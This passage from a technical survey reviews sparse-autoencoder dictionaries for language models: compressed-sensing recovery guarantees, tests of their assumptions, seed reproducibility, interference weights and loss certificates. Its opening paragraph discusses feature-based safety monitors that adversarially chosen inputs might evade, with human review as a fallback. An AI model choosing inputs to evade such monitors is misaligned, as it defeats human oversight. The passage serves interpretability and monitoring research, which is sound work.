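A monitor that must not miss a dangerous property needs the guarantee for every set of active features. Good average performance on ordinary text is not enough, particularly if somebody may choose inputs to evade the monitor. The guarantee only has to cover the feature being monitored. The linear programme of Borobia and colleagues gives the exact limit for that feature on how many features can be active at once, which may be far above the limit for the weakest feature in the dictionary. The best linear rule tolerates any error in the activation smaller than half the shortest distance between weighted averages of allowed activations with the feature on and weighted averages of those with it off. Inputs with more active features than the limit need a fallback, such as human review.

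For an average-case description, such as how much interference a layer has on typical web text, a worst-case limit answers the wrong question. Random-set theorems aren't necessary either if activations are available. Borobia and colleagues show that the expected squared interference of a linear readout with gains of one depends on the inputs only through the average products of feature strengths:

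$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ez\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(E^\top E\, C\right), \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

Here *E* is *R* with its diagonal set to zero. The average accounts for features that occur together. Suppose two features each overlap with a third by 0.1 and are each active at strength one on 5 percent of tokens. The mean squared interference on the third is 0.00105 if they are independent and 0.002 if they are always active together. A low average can still include rare, large errors, so a description for readers who care about those errors should also give the share of inputs on which some readout crosses its threshold.

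Theorems about random dictionaries are most useful in design. Someone choosing a layer's width or an autoencoder's sparsity can use Vompa's formula to calculate that most sets of 32 active features among 65,536 need about 4,200 dimensions. The pairwise proof, which covers every set, requires about 219,000, more than the 65,536 that would give each feature its own dimension.

A researcher who wants to list the active features in a stored activation can decode it with sparse optimization, so the relevant guarantee is the one for that decoder. If the decoder succeeds, that would show that the activation contains the information. To claim that the next layer reads a feature directly, the researcher needs a guarantee for a linear map with a ReLU and evidence that the layer uses it.

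## Checking whether a learned dictionary meets the assumptions

The recovery guarantees from compressed sensing hold if each activation is a sum of at most *k* fixed directions plus a small error, the directions are known, and the decoder is the one in the theorem. A sparse autoencoder doesn't automatically meet any of these assumptions, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with. Researchers therefore test the assumptions indirectly, either on artificial data with known features or by checking a real model for properties that should hold if the assumptions do.

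### The part of the activation that no atom explains

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time, on activations from Pythia-160m and the image model DINOv2. They rescaled the activations, which have 768 dimensions in both models, to length one. With a standard top-*k* encoder, the mean squared error was 0.166 on Pythia and 0.217 on DINOv2. With their other designs, the error ranged from 0.148 to 0.237.

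An error of 0.166 means that if the whole activation has length 1, the unexplained part typically has length about 0.41. That is much larger than the strength of a single feature, which is about 0.14 if the 40 active atoms are nearly perpendicular and equally strong.

With an error this large, a worst-case guarantee is not very informative. Suppose the dictionary preserved the length of sparse lists perfectly, which is the best case under the restricted isometry property. Two sparse lists that each reconstruct the activation to within 0.41 could still differ by 0.81, and the lists are only about 0.91 long.

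The direction of the unexplained part matters too. If it were random in 768 dimensions, its inner product with a given atom would typically be about 0.015, a tenth of a feature's strength, and it would barely affect most readouts. If it contains features that the dictionary lacks, some of those inner products could be much larger. To check, one can compute its inner products with all the atoms and compare their spread with that for random vectors of the same length.

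### Allowing too few active features

The researcher sets the number of active atoms before or during training, so that number can be wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when it is, using artificial activations with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. On average, two features were active at a time. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated to one another.

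In an experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an autoencoder with an average of two active atoms per input learned all five feature directions. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active atoms. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of feature 0. The component was negative when feature 0 tended to be absent from inputs that contained the others. Interference cannot be the cause, because the feature directions are orthogonal.

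An autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing features in one atom. Suppose only one atom may be active, and feature 1 appears at strength one, half the time alone and half the time with feature 0. If the autoencoder uses feature 1's own direction in both cases, the mean squared error is 0.5. Tilting that atom by 32 degrees towards feature 0 reduces the error to 0.19.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With both dictionaries limited to five active atoms, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would mean discarding the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active atoms also caused mixing, but less of it. Many atoms were still correct with 18 active, whereas every atom was affected with five.

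To find the right number of active atoms for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the inner products of all atoms with a batch of activations. Most features are absent from any one input, so if each atom represents one feature, most of these values should be near zero. Atoms that mix features give larger values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sort the values and take one from near the middle, then repeat this for autoencoders trained with different numbers of active atoms. The number that gives the lowest result should be the right one, and in the 50-feature test it was.

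On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 atoms, the value jumped once the number of active atoms fell below about 200. Small groups of atoms also predicted known properties of texts best when around 200 atoms were active. Many publicly released autoencoders have fewer than 100 active atoms, so by this measure their atoms are probably mixtures.

The test is better at ruling out numbers of active atoms that are too low than at finding the exact number. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat above 200 active atoms. In another layer, at 750 active atoms, some atoms seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single number suits them all. The artificial features were perpendicular, so the location of the minimum is less certain when the correct atoms overlap.

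If the estimate of 200 active features is about right, it is far more than the simplest guarantees cover. For 32,768 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the coherence test can certify at most 25 active features. Once 51 on/off features can be active together, there is at least one feature that no linear rule can detect on every input.

### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some properties may have no single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that varied mainly in one property, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week, and collected the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each property lay along a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. Moving an activation from the average for one value towards the average for the next changed the model's output probabilities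 smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

A dictionary can represent such a curve in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a few atoms span the subspace that contains the curve and are active for every point on it, and shattering when each atom covers its own stretch of the curve. Dilution is an intermediate case in which many redundant atoms are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

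Representing a curve with a separate atom for each piece can severely limit the recovery guarantee for the entire dictionary. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle in a plane and each has its own atom. Atoms three days apart then have an overlap of −0.90. Any three of the seven are also linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 3. No theorem that allows strengths of both signs can then guarantee recovery of more than one active feature, however the remaining atoms are arranged.

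This need not matter to someone who only wants to know the position on the circle, since a point in the plane has the same meaning whichever atoms express it. The guarantee then has to concern the plane instead of the atoms. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a curve if the curve lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace spanned by *k* atoms, the reconstruction error is small, and the coherence is below 1/(2*k* − 1). This is the ordinary coherence test, rearranged, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of active features. For a circle, *k* is 2 and the coherence must be below 1/3, so the seven-atom dictionary fails the test.

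One test of real dictionaries used five types of autoencoder trained on Llama, keeping only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each curve, atoms were then added one at a time, each chosen because it explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after many more atoms than the curve has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had atoms that tracked the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

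Overlap between atoms is a poor guide to which of them belong to the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, which gives each pair of atoms a coupling that is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for all the other atoms. Mostly positive couplings within a group indicate capture, and strongly negative ones indicate shattering. On three known structures (days, colours and temperature), with three atoms each, the couplings separated the groups clearly while overlaps did not. Nine atoms are little evidence that the method works on a whole dictionary, although it also found a plausible new group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

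### Dictionaries that point in the wrong directions

The weakest assumption seems to be that the dictionary is known. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a wrong dictionary from that of a weak decoder. They made artificial activations using 50 to 10,000 features with random directions. In the main experiments, ten features were active at a time, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activations had fewer dimensions than features, but enough for sparse recovery to work according to compressed sensing theory.

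They also withheld some combinations of features from training. In the training data, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the second half. An encoder that had learned to rely on the features that usually occur with feature 1 would do badly on the test.

For the decoder they used FISTA, an algorithm that starts afresh on each activation *x* and looks for the list of strengths *z* that minimizes

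$$\tfrac12\|x - Az\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The recovery algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that shrinks every strength towards zero. It needs no training once the dictionary *A* is given. The table gives the average correlation between the recovered and true strengths, after each atom is paired with a true feature.

| Dictionary | How the strengths are found | Correlation with the true strengths |
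|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | At least 0.83 on new combinations |
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | Its own encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| The same, frozen | FISTA, started from zero | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| The same, frozen | FISTA, started from the encoder's output | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |

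Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the problem is solvable with the true dictionary at every size they tried. Swapping in a much better decoder makes little difference with the autoencoder's dictionary, because the decoder fits the activation with atoms that point the wrong way, though a fuller comparison in the appendix shows that the swap closes part of the gap. They also varied λ over three orders of magnitude to rule out a bad setting, and the frozen dictionary performed far worse than the true one throughout.

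The learned atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their average overlap with the matching true features was 0.2 to 0.35, and the encoders mostly activated the wrong atoms. The top-*k* encoder activated ten atoms, the correct number, but only about 3 percent of the atoms it activated were the right ones.

It is unclear how well the top-*k* autoencoder does even on small problems. In one experiment with 100 features, it seemed to be an exception, with an average overlap of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.87. In a separate experiment at the same size, which varied the amount of training data, it levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45.

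A shortage of data may partly explain the failure at large sizes. The experiments that increased the number of features used 5,000 training samples throughout, so with 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature occurred in only about ten samples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 100,000 samples, but only with 100 features. In those tests, the correlation for alternating dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the autoencoders gained little or got worse. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and trained on about 82 million samples. Their best design had almost no reconstruction error, and independent runs found nearly identical dictionaries, which would be surprising unless the runs had found the true directions.

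A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well and still have the wrong directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that when only one feature is active at a time, an autoencoder with more atoms than features has many perfect solutions, some of which contain none of the true features. Training can also get stuck. For example, an autoencoder trained on the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) might use its first atom to reconstruct both as (1/2, 1/2), while its second atom is dead. A perfect solution exists, but neither adjusting the decoder alone nor making a small adjustment to the encoder alone can reduce the error.

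Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly the right width. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions had an atom that overlapped it by more than 0.8. The result depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, since a top-*k* autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent in the same setting.

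Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not measure recovery on language models. They repeated only a classification task there, using eight collections of texts. In this task, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text from the dictionary's coefficients.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M accuracy | Gemma 2 2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
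| Alternating dictionary learning with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The order is the same as in the small artificial experiments, but the differences are slight. None of the tests withheld combinations of properties, so they don't show that the autoencoders' atoms point in wrong directions on these models or fail on new combinations.

Networks trained on board games offer an intermediate test case, because the position on the board gives a list of properties the network should represent. Shi and colleagues report a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a chess model, which scored how well single dictionary atoms detect each property on a scale from 0 to 1. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the network. The information was therefore in the activations, but the dictionaries isolated only part of it.

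### Whether a feature survives a second training run

Retraining with a different random seed tests the dictionary without knowledge of the true features. If two runs give different atoms for the same network, at most one set can be the true features. Nelson and colleagues paired the atoms of separately trained top-*k* dictionaries for Pythia-160m to make the pairs as similar as possible. The average absolute overlap within a pair was 0.81. Of the atoms active on an input in either dictionary, only about 40 percent were active in both.

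Curved features may explain some of the disagreement between runs. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many sets of atoms cover a circle equally well, so two runs can represent the same circle with different atoms.

Two encoders with identical dictionaries can still activate different features for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with two pairs of atoms in the same plane. Any activation in that plane can be written as a combination of either pair, so each encoder can use a different pair and reconstruct the activation equally well. A stability check therefore has to compare the active atoms as well as the dictionaries.

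In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) ask when the verdict "this feature is recovered" must still hold if the dictionary changes. Feature *i*'s score in dictionary *A*, written $c_i(A)$, is its largest absolute overlap with any atom in *A*. The feature counts as recovered if this score is at least a threshold *t*. The distance between *A* and another dictionary *A*′, written $H(A, A')$, is the largest distance from any atom in either dictionary to the nearest atom in the other, treating opposite directions as the same.

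A feature's overlap with an atom cannot change by more than the distance the atom moves. Every score therefore changes by at most *H*, and the verdict on feature *i* must be the same in both dictionaries if

$$|c_i(A) - t| > H(A, A')$$

This is the simplest form of the certificate. Tajfar and Tajfar also prove versions for single features and for the share of features recovered. A single feature gets a positive verdict if the atom that recovers it has a close counterpart in the other dictionary. The feature's direction must be known, but on a real model it could be the direction of a linear probe for a named property.

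No certificate was wrong in any test, and the certificates were informative for small artificial changes to a dictionary. They certified no feature non-trivially across training seeds or between two checkpoints from a single training run. At the standard threshold, 55 percent of the features changed status across three seeds. The tests used toy models, synthetic dictionaries and small trained dictionaries, so this percentage may not carry over to language models.

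A rough calculation suggests that the certificates would have the same trouble there. The standard threshold is 0.87 for perpendicular features and somewhat higher for features with positive overlaps. Scores cannot exceed 1, so even a perfectly recovered feature has a margin of at most 0.13, which allows its atom to turn by less than 8 degrees between runs. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.81, the average for Pythia, are about 0.6 apart, more than four times that margin.

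More than half of the verdicts changed, but the average score over all features moved by at most 0.0054. An average can therefore stay nearly constant even though the list of recovered features depends on the seed. A claim about one feature, such as one that represents deception, requires the individual scores.

Tajfar and Tajfar also analyse leverage, which measures how much of an atom the other atoms cannot reproduce. They include a constant λ, so atom *i*'s leverage is $a_i^\top(AA^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}a_i$. If the dictionary changes by a matrix *E*, this changes by at most $3\sqrt3/(8\sqrt\lambda)$ times the largest singular value of *E*, and this factor is the smallest that always holds. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with λ at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue of $AA^\top$, the factor is 0.89. If the largest singular value of *E* is 0.01, each leverage therefore changes by less than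 0.009, while the average leverage is somewhat below 0.19. The bound is useful for rounding errors or a few further training steps, but dictionaries from different seeds are much further apart.

### Training a dictionary to be reproducible

Nelson and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between runs by changing the autoencoder. They prove that two autoencoders must learn nearly the same dictionary and the same active features, up to the order and sign of the atoms, under these conditions:

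- Both reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
- Atoms that occur in the data are distinct enough. For two inputs, take all the atoms active on either one. The eigenvalues of their Gram matrix must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.
- The combinations are varied. Any atom can be the only one that two inputs share, and any two atoms can occur on separate inputs that share none.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary in every direction.

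The remaining disagreement vanishes as ε goes to zero. The condition on eigenvalues is the restricted isometry property applied only to combinations of features that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it. This restriction also means the result holds only for inputs like those in the training data.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the condition on strengths after publication. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original version was too weak. The strengths must also vary among the inputs that share a combination in the other autoencoder, which the new condition ensures.

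The condition on combinations is probably the hardest to meet in language. If the feature "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", then any two inputs that share the first also share the second, and the condition fails. The errors of 0.15 to 0.24 on real activations are also well above zero, and the theorem gives no simple figure for how much disagreement they allow.

Their design changes the standard autoencoder by allowing negative coefficients, so that one atom can represent two opposite directions, and by penalizing overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. In the most elaborate version, the encoder also revises its choice of atoms over five steps. The table gives the share of active atoms that two runs have in common.

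| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160m | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-*k* | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Also an overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Also a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the full design was almost perfectly reproducible. The standard autoencoder was bound to do badly there because its coefficients cannot be negative, and the artificial features had strengths of both signs. On real activations, the full design gave the best reconstruction but was less reproducible than the standard one. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower reproducibility to the difficulty of training the full design. The largest improvement on Pythia came from allowing negative coefficients.

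The penalty reduced the overlap between atoms, as intended. Nelson and colleagues measure this overlap by the mean squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1. This equals the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with the others in the combination, averaged over the atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.103. For Pythia, it was 0.183 with the standard dictionary and 0.114 with the penalized one, so the penalty removed most of the excess over random directions.

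An average like this can be small even when some combination is nearly ambiguous. Even for 80 random directions, the eigenvalues range from about 0.46 to 1.75, so δ is around 0.75 although the average squared deviation is only 0.1. Anyone applying the theorem should therefore also report the smallest eigenvalue.

Tang and colleagues propose another remedy, called feature anchoring, which ties some learned features to known directions. They report much better recovery on artificial data and improvements on real activations. The method requires knowing some directions in advance, for example from labelled data.

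### The order of the checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from those that need only an existing dictionary to those that need new training runs. The certificate comes last because its value depends on all the other checks.

1. Write down what the theorem assumes about signs, the number of active features, the size of the error and the decoder. Remove dead atoms and rescale the rest to length one.
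2. Measure the unexplained part on activations not used in training. Compare its length with the strength of a typical feature, and its inner products with the atoms with those of a random vector. If it is several times longer than a typical strength, a worst-case guarantee is out of reach.
3. Keep the dictionary fixed and replace the encoder with per-input sparse inference. If the active atoms change a lot, a guarantee for one decoder does not apply to the other's output.
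4. Look for groups of atoms that fire in related contexts and lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are atoms. Treat each group as one object, because no guarantee can cover its atoms separately.
5. Train autoencoders with several numbers of active atoms, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400. Discard those on the steep part of the decoder-projection curve, and repeat steps 2 to 4 if the number changes.
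6. Apply the same training recipe to artificial activations with the same width, dimension, number of active features and sample size, including some correlated features. If it does not find the true directions there, it is unlikely to find them in a network.
7. Retrain on the real activations with at least three seeds. Compare both the matched atoms and the sets of active atoms, and list the atoms that recur in every run.
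8. Compute the smallest eigenvalue for combinations of atoms that occur together, then the recovery certificate. Restrict any claim about individual features to the atoms that recurred in step 7.

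## Testing whether overlap affects what the model does

Even if a dictionary passes all these checks, its overlaps show only which features could interfere. On real inputs, interference can cancel out or even help, and a later threshold or ReLU may remove what is left.

### Two overlapping features that a detector reads correctly

Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.3, and each is either off or on at strength one. A detector takes the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction and reports the feature as on if the result is above 0.5.

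| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Reported as on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | feature 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | feature 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | both |

The detector is right in all four cases, although three of them involve interference.

The expected squared error still includes that interference. Borobia and colleagues give this error as $\operatorname{tr}(E^\top E\,C)$, where *E* contains the overlaps between different features and *C* contains the average products of their strengths. Here $E^\top E$ is 0.09 times the identity, so if each feature is on for 5 percent of inputs, the expected squared error is 0.09 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.009, even though the detector never makes a mistake.

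But an overlap of 0.3 isn't always safe. If a third feature also overlaps feature 1 by 0.3, features 2 and 3 together add 0.6 to feature 1's readout when both are fully on, which causes a false alarm. Feature 2 alone can cause the same false alarm at strength 2. If the overlap is −0.3 and feature 2 is fully on, feature 1 at strength 0.7 has a readout of only 0.4, so the detector misses it.

### Weighting overlaps by how features are used

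Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference of two atoms as a product of three factors:

$$I_{ij} = \langle a_i, a_j\rangle \times \pi_{ij} \times M_{ij}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both atoms are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.9 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. If two atoms have an overlap of 0.1 and are both active on 5 percent of inputs, with an average product of 2, their effective interference is 0.01. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.5 that are both active on only 0.1 percent of inputs, with an average product of 20, have the same effective interference, so reporting the factors separately is useful.

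Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of sparse autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, with 16,384 atoms and 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between atoms rose while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. The dictionaries seemed to be getting worse when judged by overlap alone.

The simplest type of encoder shows why training mainly separates atoms that occur together. Suppose the encoder reads each atom with the atom's own unit-length direction and has no bias. For a set *S* of active atoms, the strengths are then $z_S = A_S^\top x$. If these are also the strengths that best reconstruct the activation, the remaining error is perpendicular to every active atom, so $A_S^\top(x - A_S z_S) = 0$. Combining the two equations gives

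$$(A_S^\top A_S - I)\,z_S = 0$$

If the strengths vary in every direction, this can hold only if the active atoms are perpendicular to one another. It puts no restriction on atoms that never occur together.

Most autoencoders give the encoder its own directions, so cross-talk in the encoder can differ from overlap in the decoder. The cross-talk from atom *j* to atom *i* is the inner product of encoder direction *i* with $a_j$, which can be zero even when the two atoms overlap. In the autoencoders with separate encoders, pairs that were often and strongly active together tended to have positive overlaps but almost no cross-talk. The Welch bound still applies to linear readouts as a whole, so cross-talk cannot be zero for every pair, but it can be concentrated in pairs that rarely occur together.

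Effective interference also measures how much the pairs contribute to the squared length of the reconstruction. In the autoencoders with separate encoders, the absolute values of these contributions summed to roughly 40 to 50 percent of that squared length, and the net contribution was 15 to 25 percent. The absolute sum is hard to interpret without a control, because 40 equally strong atoms in random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 110 percent, and unequal strengths would lower that. The net contribution of random directions would be close to zero, so the positive net figure is better evidence of learned structure.

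Costa and Tolooshams call positive terms constructive and negative ones destructive, but they warn that the sign doesn't show whether a term improves the reconstruction or affects the model's behaviour.

### When interference adds to the signal

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that interference can make a feature's readout more accurate. They divided Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each block contained. Each word is thus a known feature, and the words occur together as they do in real text. About 1.6 million blocks served as training data for small autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues, which reconstruct the value of word *i* as

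$$\hat z_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 z_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle z_j + b_i\Big)$$

The vector $w_i$ is the word's learned direction and need not have length one.

If two words always occur together, a network can store both in one dimension with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$. Each word contributes 1/2 to its own readout and 1/2 to the other's. Both readouts are then 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, so there is no error. The formula for expected squared error requires a gain of one, meaning that each word contributes 1 to its own readout. Rescaling to meet this requirement doubles both readouts, and the formula then gives an error of 2*p* if the pair occurs in a share *p* of blocks. A certificate based on gains of one can therefore predict an error that the network doesn't make. But if one of the words appeared alone, both readouts would be 0.5.

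The same thing happens with many features if the rank of the matrix *C* is at most the number of dimensions. The best linear autoencoder then reconstructs every feature exactly, and the interference on feature *i* is $(1-\|w_i\|^2)z_i$, which is the part missing from the feature's own contribution. Real text meets this rank condition only approximately, so the autoencoders also use negative biases and the ReLU to suppress false positives.

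Solutions that use constructive interference also need smaller weights. In the linear case, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to the number of dimensions, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about one for each feature represented. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference.

In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance of the twelve month names, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. "Christmas" alone produced a readout of only 0.2, and words such as "December" raised it towards 1. For "Beatles", interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation samples containing it. The autoencoder could almost never reconstruct the band members' names alone, but it explained more than half of their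 variance in context.

Only some words benefit in this way. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder.

The drawback of constructive interference is a weaker readout in unusual contexts, such as "Christmas in July". The experiments by Prieto and colleagues use the same directions for reading and writing, so they don't show how common this arrangement is in large language models.

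### Connections that exist only because of overlap

Overlap also affects the connections between features. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on a later feature or output token, and researchers calculate it by multiplying the matrices along the path between them. Many researchers hope to use these weights to work out a model's circuits, the steps by which it computes its output. But the path usually has fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features can have a nonzero connection that the computation doesn't need. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such a connection an interference weight in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

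In the triangle, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A circuit that copies them needs only three weights of 1, but this arrangement adds six weights of −1/2. These negative weights result from fitting three features into two dimensions, but someone reading the table of weights might conclude that each feature is meant to suppress the other two.

Olah and colleagues trained a larger copying network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2 percent of the time. It had 100 useful connections and 9,900 interference connections. If every useful connection had a weight of one, the root mean square of the interference weights would be at least 0.20, by the Welch bound. A second network trained with a different random seed had similar useful weights but unrelated interference weights.

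Copying is unusually easy to analyse because the useful weights stand out by their size. In a harder test, Olah and colleagues put 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to imitate a sparse set of random connections. The useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues suggest two definitions of interference for such cases. One is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the circuit would have without the compression. The other classifies a weight by how much removing it changes the loss. Neither is practical to compute for every pair of features in a large model. They describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

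*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later supported the main idea in a toy model. It ranks the model's weights by removing many of them together, which accounts for nonlinear interactions between them. Removing the lowest-ranked weights lowered the loss below the full model's, so some of the interference weights were harmful.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a badly learned dictionary can't be the cause.

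To find such weights, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when the weight is missing. They calculated effectiveness with the true Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, whereas Javidnia's gradient-based pair weights use the empirical Fisher matrix. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN".

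The whole model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70 percent of these raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked much worse. Still, large weights aren't always misleading, since the largest ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text corresponded to plausible next tokens.

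Filtering out interference did not leave a small, readable circuit. In a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, and many of these had only tiny effects. Turner and colleagues suspect a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

A filter that takes less compute gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset. The adjusted weights describe how the model behaves on that dataset, so they may miss a connection that matters on other text.

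### Reducing overlap and editing the model

In their experiment with an overlap penalty, Miller and colleagues also tested whether less overlap makes edits more precise. They found 12 features for male first names in their modified versions of Gemma 2 2B and chose 30 mathematics problems about men. In each problem they replaced one name's feature with another's, making 3,960 edits in total. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty. Mathematical accuracy after the edits was about the same.

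They also measured side effects. The table shows the share of the original answer's tokens that the edited answer keeps in the same order, and a distance between the features used in the two answers.

| Penalty | Share of the original answer preserved | Distance between features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

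The overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, but the two weaker penalties made the side effects worse. Only the strongest penalty improved both measures, and the improvement was slight. Each row comes from a single fine-tuned model, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The result on names is decent evidence that overlap can interfere with edits, but the amount of overlap doesn't reliably predict the side effects.

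Miller and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the intended and actual output probabilities after an edit. It assumes that the model reads each feature with the feature's own direction and that the readouts affect the output scores through a fixed matrix *B*. Averaged over features, the squared difference is at most

$$\tfrac12\|B\|^2\Big(\operatorname{tr}(E^\top E\,C) + \delta^2 s\Big)$$

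where δ is the change in strength, *s* is the average sum of one atom's squared overlaps with the others, and ‖*B*‖ is the largest factor by which *B* can stretch a vector. The first term is the expected squared error from before, and the second is the extra error due to the edit.

The Welch bound implies that *s* is at least 27.4 for 65,536 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so the theorem's bound gives no information once ‖*B*‖δ exceeds about 0.38. Miller and colleagues inserted features at a strength of 200. The theorem shows why less overlap should help, but it gives no useful limit for edits that large unless the output hardly responds to the features.

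Editing several features at once requires another test, because the joint effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept or removed groups of features and measured how the model's behaviour changed. In 18 combinations of model and behaviour, separate effects predicted joint effects better for learned features than for rotated versions of the same coordinates. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of new feature combinations in all 18 cases, so the separate effects did not simply add up.

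### A certificate on the model's loss

A different kind of certificate limits the model's loss instead of the overlap. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers unchanged. This substitute may use only atoms that were active in a separate calibration text. With a chosen confidence, the original model's expected loss on new text is at most the sum of

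- the substitute's average loss on held-out samples,
- the average absolute difference between the losses of the model and an unrestricted substitute,
- the share of samples that need an atom missing from the calibration text, multiplied by the width of the possible range of losses,
- a margin for sampling error.

The test mixes the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to keep the loss within a finite range. As a result, even a perfect prediction has a loss of almost one bit.

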